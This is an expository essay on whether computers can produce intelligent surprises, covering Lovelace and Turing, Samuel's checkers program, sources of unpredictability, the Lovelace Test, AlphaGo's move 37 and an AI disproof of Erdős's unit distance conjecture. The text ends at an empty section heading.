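# Unpredictable but Intelligent Computers: Whether AI Can Surprise Its Makers, and How Predictability Relates to Reason

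## The hope that a computer could surprise its makers

A computer is unpredictable to someone who cannot say in advance what it will do. Programmers see this every day, usually because of a bug. Since the first designs for general-purpose computers, mathematicians and engineers have also argued about whether a machine could do something that nobody foresaw and that turns out to be clever rather than random. Some hoped for this as a sign that machines could think, and some feared it. Others denied that it could happen, arguing that a computer only carries out the instructions people give it.

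People tend to treat two questions as one in this argument. The first is whether machines can produce intelligent surprises, and whether such surprises begin at a threshold, meaning a level of size, training or ability at which behaviour changes in kind or very steeply. The second is how predictability relates to reason in general. An agent's degree of reason is how reliably it chooses what its goals and information best support. For AI models, researchers instead measure capability, meaning the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. A better reasoner might be harder to predict because it finds things that others miss, or easier to predict because there is often only one best thing to do.

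### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The classic statement of the doubt dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the long notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating what the engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

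People usually quote that passage alone, but the rest of the notes complicates it. Lovelace thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations of harmony in a form it could work on. She also pointed out that the engine could solve a problem that nobody had solved before, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations, for example, takes 330 groups of operations, and the engine could run them all from three punched cards. A person could prepare those cards without knowing what numbers would come out. Lovelace considered giving the engine arbitrary laws to get results that no one would otherwise have thought of, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement". She therefore accepted that the engine could produce results its operators did not know, but denied that it was the author of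 those results.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed judging machine thought by conversation, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave several answers to what he called Lady Lovelace's objection. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark described the machines she knew about and did not rule out a later machine that learns. He then considered a sharper version, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

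Turing had a modest reason for being surprised by machines. He calculated in a hurry, assumed that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, and had forgotten the assumption by the time the experiment proved him wrong. Such surprises are very weak evidence of machine intelligence, since a badly designed bridge can surprise a careless engineer in the same way. Turing expected critics to say that the machine deserves no credit for them. He replied that finding something surprising takes a creative mental act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine, which is true but does not quite answer the critics.

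Turing's diagnosis of the objection is much better. He suggested that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all of its consequences at once, which no mind does. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, yet centuries of study have not worked out all their consequences. Someone can therefore know everything that was put into a machine without knowing what it will do.

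Towards the end of the paper Turing turned to machines that learn. The teacher of such a machine, he expected, would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, while still being able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Ordinary computing is the reverse case, since there the programmer struggles to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Most programs that one could load into a computer would do something senseless or apparently random. Intelligent behaviour "presumably" departs from the complete discipline of computation, he wrote, but only slightly, so that it does not become random or fall into pointless loops. He offered no way to measure the departure. Still, this is roughly the form that the hope has kept: a machine loose enough to go beyond what its makers foresaw, and disciplined enough for the result to make sense. (He also compared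 minds to atomic piles below and above critical size, a comparison that belongs to the question of thresholds.)

### Wiener, Samuel and a game of checkers

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers and improved with practice. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that eight or ten hours of machine time were enough for a program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

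No computer could follow every path through a game of checkers, which would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. The program looked a few moves ahead, at least three in the opening and up to twenty where captures were pending, and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features of the board, such as how many more pieces one side had than the other. It then worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. If move A allows replies leading to scores of 7 and −5, and move B allows replies leading to 3 and 1, the program rates A at −5 and B at 1, and plays B.

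One form of learning was memory. The program stored positions from earlier games with their calculated scores. When a search three moves deep ended on a stored position, the stored score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Another form changed how the program scored positions. For this, Samuel supplied the rules of the game, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not the correct weights, which he did not know. He also fixed by hand the rule that having more pieces than the opponent was good. Had he made it bad instead, practice would have made the program better at losing its pieces.

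Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took the checkers programs as proof against the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote in his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". After ten to twenty hours of play and training, a checkers program could beat its programmer. Wiener credited such programs with originality, both in tactics that "may be quite unforeseen" and in the way they weighted their strategy.

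Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build. He was more worried that this understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism is useless. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

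Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In extracts from Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

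His position hardly changed in twenty years. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that the program consistently beat Samuel, who was unimpressed. Samuel explained that it had no knowledge that people could not have, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He conceded one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but thought anyone building it was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Samuel (1981), in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, still wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

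Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel cared about where a machine's aims come from and whether anything besides its program and data determines what it does. His checkers program supports him on both points. It tried to win because he had told it what winning was. Wiener cared about whether people can foresee what a machine will do, and the same program supports him. A programmer who doesn't know the right weights and then loses to the program that found them has put its moves into the machine only in the sense that someone who states the axioms of geometry has put in every theorem. Turing had already described this confusion between supplying the premises and foreseeing their consequences.

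However, Wiener's case also has a gap, because his evidence for the programs' originality was the impressions of people who had played against them, and he described no particular move. An intelligent surprise here means an action that competent observers thought improbable and that proves good by a standard they fixed beforehand. A general impression of originality cannot establish that any move met both conditions.

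### Determinism and predictability

Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will raises the question of free will in computers. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, Larry Hauser reads Lovelace's remark partly as a worry that computers are deterministic and so cannot choose as people do. Hauser answers that human bodies are physical systems too, so if people are still free, computers might be as well. Adding randomness would not settle the matter, because "choice is not chance".

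Determinism is a narrower property than the debate about free will suggests. A system is deterministic if the same state and the same input always give the same next state. Turing illustrated this with a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A table with six entries gives the next position in every case. Anyone who has the table, the starting position and a record of the lever can predict whether the lamp will be lit at any later time. In principle, such a table could also describe the computer at Manchester, but that machine had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so nobody could write the table down.

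A small, fully deterministic system can be practically impossible to predict for someone who sees only its inputs and outputs. Turing put a program on the Manchester machine that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Trying all 10¹⁶ possible numbers at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years, but Turing, who had the program, could work out any reply by following its steps.

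So predictability needs a predictor. Call whatever makes the decision the agent, whether it is a person, a program or a language model working on a task. An observer is anyone else who tries to say in advance what the agent will do. Predictability is then how well a given predictor, with stated information and computing power, can forecast a given feature of the agent's behaviour. (The agent can be its own predictor too, which raises special difficulties.)

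### Four sources of unpredictability

An observer can fail to predict for quite different reasons, and only one of them has much to do with intelligence.

The best forecast for a fair die gives each face a probability of one in six, and studying earlier throws does not improve it. Some computers have had a similar random element built in. Turing noted that an onlooker normally cannot tell such a machine from one that bases its decisions on the digits of π, which involve no chance.

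The second source is ignorance of the mechanism, and those digits are a small example of it. An observer who sees only the sequence 4197169399 has no reason to expect a 3 next, but can look it up once told that these are decimals 36 to 45 of π. Turing's number program was likewise unpredictable only to people who had not seen the program.

*Sensitivity to initial conditions.* Here the observer knows the rule perfectly and still fails, because the rule magnifies small errors. Turing gave a physical illustration: moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. The standard mathematical example is the map x → Rx(1−x), which ecologists use as a crude model of an animal population from one year to the next, with x as a fraction of some maximum. One takes a number between 0 and 1, applies the rule, and feeds the result back in. When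 R is near 4 the sequence is usually chaotic. The arithmetic is easiest at R = 4 exactly, where 0.300 becomes 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.840. Two starting values that differ by one thousandth give:

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
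| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.808 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

Either sequence predicts the other fairly well for about five steps, but the forecast is useless by the tenth. While the gap between the two is small, it roughly doubles per step on average, so measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

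Turing held that digital computers are free of this problem because their states are distinct, and a slight electrical disturbance does not push the machine from one state into another. He was right about physical disturbances, but his point does not cover changes in the input. A computer running the map above produces exactly the same results if it gets the same digits, and entirely different results if a single digit differs.

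A computer can surprise its makers by being more skilled than they are. A beginner watching a chess master can know the rules, see the whole board and know the master's aim, yet fail to guess the next move because they cannot find the good reason behind it. Yampolskiy (2019) made this point in *Unpredictability of AI* about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers knew that it would play to win, but not which move it would make at each turn.

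The old hope was about skill, which behaves unlike the other three sources. Choosing moves by throwing a die makes them hard to guess but also loses the game. A skilled player's moves may be just as hard to guess, but the result becomes easier to forecast. It therefore helps to separate action prediction (forecasting the particular move, sentence or step) from outcome prediction (forecasting the result without the steps).

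In practice, a program can surprise its maker for several reasons at once. When Samuel lost to his own program, it was the better player, but he also had not memorised its weights and could not carry out such a long search in his head.

### Who predicts, what they predict, and with what resources

The claim that Samuel's program was unpredictable is neither true nor false until we specify what the predictor knows and how fast it can calculate. An opponent who knew only a few earlier games could not have named the program's next move. Samuel could have worked it out by hand from a full printout of the program and its memory, but not in the thirty seconds or so that the machine took. A second IBM 704 running an exact copy of the program would have predicted every move correctly. Turing had stated the general principle that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine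 of this type.

Predictability depends as much on what one tries to predict as on who is predicting. Anybody could have forecast that the program would make a legal move, and by 1964 anybody who knew its record could have forecast that it would beat Samuel. Similarly, someone who knows the chaotic map's starting value only to three decimals cannot say where x will be after twenty steps. But that person can predict that x will spend about 41 per cent of a long run within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, because this is true for nearly every starting value.

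Sweeping statements about unpredictable AI often leave out who is predicting, what they are predicting, and how accurate they must be. Yampolskiy is more careful than most and specifies all three, so one can argue about whether his claim is true. He claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than themselves, even if they know its final goals, though he adds that statistical forecasts may still do better than guessing.

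### Why a language model can answer the same prompt differently

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, deliberately add chance to a nearly deterministic mechanism. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose that after some question the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "perhaps" 0.3 and "no" 0.1. Two runs will begin with the same word only 46 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Once they differ, the network computes all later probabilities from different text, and the answers can become very different. Without knowing the draw, even an observer with a perfect copy of the network could predict the first word correctly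 at most 60 per cent of the time, by guessing "yes".

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the routine squares the probabilities and rescales them, so "yes" rises to 0.78 and "no" falls to 0.02. At zero, it always takes the most likely token. The draws usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure much like Turing's digits of π, which repeats its sequence when it restarts from the same number. Even at temperature zero, large services sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. The hardware may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, which changes the rounding in the last digits. That small difference can swap two tokens that were almost tied.

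## When a surprise counts as intelligent

A surprise counts as intelligent only if competent observers consider it improbable and it is good by a standard they set beforehand. Either condition is easy to meet without the other.

### Improbable and good

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 crossings of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Suppose a program picks each move at random from the empty crossings. After 36 moves without captures, 325 crossings are empty, so an observer who knows this gives each of them a probability of about 0.3 per cent of being chosen next. The program loses even though all its moves are improbable.

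Something similar happened in the first game of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, when the program's 44th move put a rook on a square that nobody expected. The statistician Nate Silver later learned from interviews that a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it had played one at random, with no reasoning behind it. Deep Blue lost that game, but Kasparov spent the next one wondering what the program had calculated, and lost.

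Good moves are often just as poor evidence of intelligence, because they are easy to predict. When one chess player takes a queen and the other can safely take back, even a beginner can predict the recapture. Similarly, a pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers without surprising anyone.

The two conditions must also hold for the same action, because a low probability alone is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose a model of human Go players gives 200 of those 325 empty crossings a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The chance that a player will choose one of the 200 is then 2 per cent, so a person who makes a hundred moves in such positions will play about two of them. Nearly all will be blunders, and only rarely will such an improbable move also be among the best on the board.

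The observers must be competent because anyone can be surprised by a subject they know nothing about or, like Turing with his circuits, by their own carelessness. The standard must exist beforehand because people easily find merit in an accident once they have seen it. But a lucky move can meet both conditions. If there is one best move, the lottery program will find it about once in 325 tries, so a single success is weak evidence of skill unless the agent can repeat it.

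### The Lovelace Test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Bello and Ferrucci complained that Turing's conversation test encourages programmers to trick the judges. They proposed judging machine originality instead by what the machine's makers understand. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) summarizes their test as having three conditions. The agent must produce some output, it must be able to repeat the processes that led to that output (which rules out a hardware fluke), and neither its maker nor anyone else with the maker's knowledge and resources can explain how it did it.

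Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci dismissed Turing's remark that machines often surprised him. One of their examples, which the blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) reproduces, is a factory robot that bolts a spare tyre to a car's bumper because of a bug. Some designers see the result and take it for the first step towards a new kind of vehicle. They argued that the robot deserves no credit for this, and that computers deserve none for their other surprises, which come from human carelessness or faulty hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that people originate something almost every time they talk, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that nothing in the argument shows that a computer cannot do the same.

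Riedl reports the objection that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build the agent could also work out, given enough time, how it produced its output and, if the agent learns, which data led to it.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as an explanation. The makers of a neural network can record every multiplication behind an answer. If such a record is an explanation, the objection is correct and no ordinary computer can pass the test, whatever it produces. The test then couldn't be used to judge any particular output. People would fail it too, as soon as neuroscientists could record a brain in the same detail.

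However, people do not usually count a complete record as an explanation. A network with ten billion weights performs roughly ten billion multiplications for each word. Someone who checked one per second would need more than 300 years to follow the choice of a single word, and would still not know why that word suited the sentence. But if an explanation has to be something the makers can understand, the Lovelace Test becomes far too easy. An image classifier that labelled a photograph of a bus as an ostrich every time would pass, despite the error, if its makers could not say why it did so.

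In an interview for Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord predicted that people who build black-box systems would claim to have met his requirement. He answered that such systems learn relatively simple functions, like keeping a car in its lane, which people understand perfectly well even if they don't know how the machine came to approximate them. A good novel would impress him, because nobody has an algorithm for writing one. The difficulty of the task is a reasonable thing to care about, but it is an added condition, and he judges actual machines mostly by it.

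The test also depends on what people can explain afterwards, but an intelligent surprise depends on what they expected. A proof that astonishes mathematicians is no less of an achievement once they understand every line of it.

Riedl's revision drops the requirement that the makers be baffled. A human evaluator picks a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints in plain language. The agent passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is of the right type and meets all the constraints. A referee can veto demands that an average person could not meet, and nobody judges the work's beauty. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens abduct the young man and his girlfriend has to save the planet with the help of a talking cat. He wrote in 2014 that no story generator could pass, but current chatbots handle such requests easily.

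He also proposed a score. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each round until the agent fails. If three evaluators stop at rounds 4, 6 and 2, the agent scores (4 + 6 + 2)/3 = 4. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but the agent fails the last round of each series, so it passes only three on average. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) calls the 2001 test rather abstract and objects that the revised one takes an enormous amount of human work.

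Riedl's constraints are a standard fixed in advance, which the 2001 test lacked. Surprise plays only an indirect part, because a sceptical evaluator chooses constraints she expects the machine to fail to meet. Riedl took his idea of surprise from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who described it as the experience of realising that something one thought highly improbable has happened, and he saw no clear way to measure it. One way is to record the probability beforehand, which is roughly what happened, by accident, in a Go match in Seoul.

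### Move 37 and move 78

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo had learned from about 30 million moves in human games to estimate how likely a person was to play each move. It had then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it used these estimates to focus its search on plausible moves, but it chose its move by looking ahead and estimating who would probably win from the positions it reached.

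On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, placing its stone diagonally next to one of Lee's. Conventional teaching advised against shoulder hits so far from the edge because they let the opponent take solid territory underneath. Google reported after the match that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. The commentator Michael Redmond, a leading professional, checked his board against the monitor to make sure he had copied the move correctly. His colleague first took it for a mistake. Lee thought for nearly fifteen minutes before he replied. A professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that no experienced human would have played the move.

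There is unusually good evidence that the move was improbable. The 1 in 10,000 figure came from a model built on human games, before anyone knew how the game would end, and the experts in the room were as surprised as the figure would suggest. But the figure was the chance that a human would play the move. Spectators who had already seen AlphaGo play strange moves may have thought it much more likely than that to play another, and someone running a copy of the program could have made a still better forecast.

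AlphaGo's victory does not show that the move was good, because a stronger player can make a poor move and still win, and the win can make the move look profound. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), called the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. That judgment still depends on the result of the game. Better evidence came in 2019 from KataGo, a later and stronger program that had not learned from human games. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move.

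After losing the first three games, Lee surprised AlphaGo in turn in the fourth. With move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. Google gives this move the same probability, 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had not foreseen it and replied badly. Its play deteriorated over the next several moves, and Lee won his only game of the match.

Move 78 has held up less well under later analysis than move 37, however. Players who went over it in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* found a stronger reply than AlphaGo's, one that would have made the game much harder for Lee. The move was superb if the standard is winning against the opponent at the board, but a good try that worked if the standard is holding up against the best reply. Both standards are sensible, so one has to choose between them before looking at the result.

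Bringsjord refused to count move 37 at all. In the Mind Matters interview, he argued that a fast enough machine running a simple search would play one mysterious and effective move after another, and that Go is intrinsically easy because people can define perfect play. Hassabis also thinks the move fell short of true invention, which for him would mean devising a game as deep as Go rather than finding a new strategy in it. Both may be right about invention, but the move was still strong, and the best-informed people in the world did not expect it.

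### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. For large n, Erdős found that a finer grid does better, because points can then also be one unit apart along diagonals. With a spacing of 1/5, a point is one unit from the four points five steps along its row or column, and from the eight points three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes twelve neighbours at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/√65 there are sixteen, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

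These counts come from factorisation. The grid point a steps across and b steps up corresponds to the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian integer factors: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin. The four possible products can each be rotated into four positions, which gives the sixteen neighbours. Each further prime that splits this way doubles the number of neighbours. But these primes get larger (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on), so the circle grows too, and the grid needs far more points to contain it.

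Erdős's best grids of n points have about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs exactly one unit apart, where C is a constant. C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has substantially more such pairs. The best upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), which left a wide gap between the bound and his conjecture.

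Most mathematicians agreed with Erdős. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) is a good record of their views. Noga Alon describes the conjecture as the common belief and supposes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about it a little and never considered trying to disprove it. Erdős had offered 500 dollars for a proof or a disproof. There was also some mathematical evidence for the conjecture, since Alon and two colleagues had shown that it holds for most other ways of defining distance in the plane.

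On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and had given it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances.

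Erdős had kept to one number system and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. These are algebraic number fields, which one builds by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The argument runs as follows, in the simplified version by Alon and colleagues:

1. Choose a field whose elements each have f different images in the plane. Taken together, the images place the field's whole numbers on a regular lattice in a space of 2f dimensions. The field is of a special type in which a number whose image has length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them.
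2. Choose a prime that splits into f pairs of factors in this field. The worked example uses 101. Picking from each pair, as with 5 and 13 above, gives a number of combinations that grows exponentially with f.
3. In these fields the factors are not always actual numbers, so some combinations are useless. They fall into a limited number of classes, however. If there are more combinations than classes, many must share a class, and from those one can construct many numbers of length exactly 1.
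4. Take all the lattice points in a box of fixed size and keep only one of their f images. The result is a set of points in the plane, like the shadow of a high-dimensional grid. Any two that differ by one of the numbers from step 3 are exactly one unit apart.

This works only if the number of classes does not grow too fast as f increases. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences of fields in which it grows slowly enough. Suppose each increase of f by one multiplies the number of points by at most 1,000 and the average number of neighbours by at least 1.1. Then n points have at least n^δ neighbours each on average, where the exponent δ = log 1.1 / log 1,000, or about 0.014, no longer shrinks as n grows.

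Those two multipliers are only for illustration. The explicit example in the simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n needs about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^δ reaches 2. Within days, Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) sharpened every step and reached an exponent of 1.014114. The true exponent is between that and 4/3.

The proof has stood up to checking. Mathematicians went through it by hand, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. That version assumes two older published theorems, which the team compared with their sources by hand. A separate formalisation of roughly 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems.

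The model could also repeat its success, solving the problem about half the time with the largest computation budget OpenAI tried, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. The mathematician Xiao Ma soon found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could solve it too with a small hint.

There is also a strong case for calling the disproof improbable, because only a false conjecture can be validly disproved. Anyone who gave the conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being false could give at most a 5 per cent chance to a valid disproof, whether by a machine or a person. Some of the surprise was therefore about geometry, and a human disproof would have caused it too. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put this one in a top-ten list on 16 April. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually,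 but not within a month.

### Recombining known tools

Opinions differ on how original the disproof was. Alon called it "an outstanding achievement" and the construction elegant and clever. The number theorist Arul Shankar concluded that current models can have ingenious original ideas and carry them through. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, without hesitation. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, made a more modest claim. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he said that the model had "executed like an amazing mathematician" but had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

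Gowers was less impressed than his verdict on the paper suggests. He misheard the news at first and believed for an evening that the model had proved the conjecture. He thought a proof would require a major new idea, and that if a model had found one, mathematicians might soon be out of work. He was relieved to learn that the result was a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, although he did not claim that this had happened.

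To make the difference precise, Gowers suggested measuring a proof by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert can replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers proposed a difficulty of about 2^k + t, where t is the time the reconstruction takes. In this case the list might be short, with hints to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to try fields of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. "Look for a counterexample" would be worth one bit if proof and disproof seemed equally likely. For someone who gives disproof a chance of 1 in 20, it is worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and Gowers thought such a measure should include this surprise. He still guessed that the total was well below that for the best human work on a related problem of Erdős's, in which Larry Guth and Nets Katz used several unexpected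 ideas.

A short list of hints can still be hard to find without help. Sawin explained why experts would have given up. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid uses one fixed field and a growing box, but this gives his bound again whichever field you choose, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size and didn't find one. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea intimidating and knew that such attempts often fail.

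Melanie Matchett Wood takes the opposite view. She believes that the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. She adds that nobody had any reason to assemble them. If she is right, the achievement was smaller than it looked but just as surprising, because observers' expectations depend on what they know at the time, not on what they could have found out.

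Recombining known tools meets the definition because the definition concerns the action, which here was to connect class field towers with a question about dots on a plane. The tools were decades old, yet Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample among number fields, had stopped short of the step that makes the approach work. Bubeck's remark is misleading about the disproof as a whole, although it is true of the parts. A rule that only new parts count would also disqualify a lot of admired human work. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians, compares the disproof to Hao Huang's short, clever proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a well-known problem that experts had failed to solve for years.

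It is harder to say how much of the success was insight and how much was stamina. According to Shankar, the model's written reasoning went quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly in search of a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. Scientific American reports that outside experts have seen only an edited version of this reasoning, so they can't check the original for the judgement that Shankar's description suggests. Wood also says the model's paper did not properly credit closely related earlier work, which makes it difficult to tell which ideas the model found and which it remembered. Anyone who defines intelligence as insight can reasonably wait for more evidence, but under the definition used here, patience that reliably finds what experts miss is enough.

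### Multiplying integers

The multiplication method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about n log n, which for million-digit numbers means tens of millions of steps instead of a trillion. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer than n log n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed this and other results that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Harvey wrote in a note on the algorithm that mathematicians had widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

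This result meets the definition more simply than the geometry does. Computer scientists had been counting steps this way for decades, so nobody could have adjusted the standard to fit the result. The improbability is also well documented. Harvey, who had helped find the method that the new algorithm beats, was one of the people best placed to judge it.

Still, one should not set the prior probability too low. Nobody had proved that n log n was the limit, and experts had been wrong about this problem before. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could improve on n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, heard him say so at a seminar and found a faster method within about a week. Both conjectures rested largely on capable people's failure to do better, which is also why so many believed Erdős. Evidence of that kind gets weaker when a new kind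 of system starts searching, especially one that will try approaches unlikely to work.

### Where answers can be checked

All of these surprises come from fields where results can be checked reliably. The rules of Go determine who won, and a proof is valid only if every step holds. OpenAI gave this as a reason for testing its models on mathematics. Reliable checking lets people recognise a good surprise. It also helps to produce one, because a machine can work through a long list of problems while people keep only the answers that pass. Litt observes that the best autonomous results in mathematics have come from this approach. Wood warns that the published successes leave out all the times a model wrongly claimed to have a proof, and that it is often easier for a model to convince people than to be correct.

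Without a standard of success agreed in advance, an intelligent surprise and a confident mistake can look the same for a long time. Even Bringsjord would face this problem with his novel, since he asked only for one "of the right type" and would have to decide what that meant after reading it. Or suppose an AI recommends that a government close its busiest port, and every economist consulted finds the idea absurd. The advice may be brilliant, but unless people have agreed beforehand on what would count as success, supporters and critics will each choose their own measure ten years later. They also won't be able to compare the result with what would have happened had the port stayed open.

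## Whether there is a threshold

The idea that machines become surprising at a threshold combines three claims: that abilities jump when a system reaches a certain scale, that nobody could have forecast the jump, and that a system past that scale behaves in ways both surprising and intelligent. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, water boils abruptly, but at a predictable temperature.

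### Turing's atomic pile

Turing raised the possibility of a threshold in 1950, while answering Lovelace. He wrote that a machine given an idea by a person may respond and then fall quiet, like a struck piano string. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) below critical size, in which an entering neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

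The comparison has simple arithmetic behind it. If each idea leads to k further ideas on average, one idea leads to k ideas, then k², and so on. When k is below 1, the total number of ideas, including the first, is 1/(1 − k). That makes 2 ideas when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. A steady rise in k can therefore take the total from a few ideas to an unlimited number.

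This is a real threshold, but it supports only the claim that there is a jump. Physicists can predict the jump in a pile by measuring k in a small one and calculating the critical size. And a supercritical mind might produce endless nonsense, because the arithmetic covers only the number of ideas, not their quality. Turing did not say how to count ideas, and he described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

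### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

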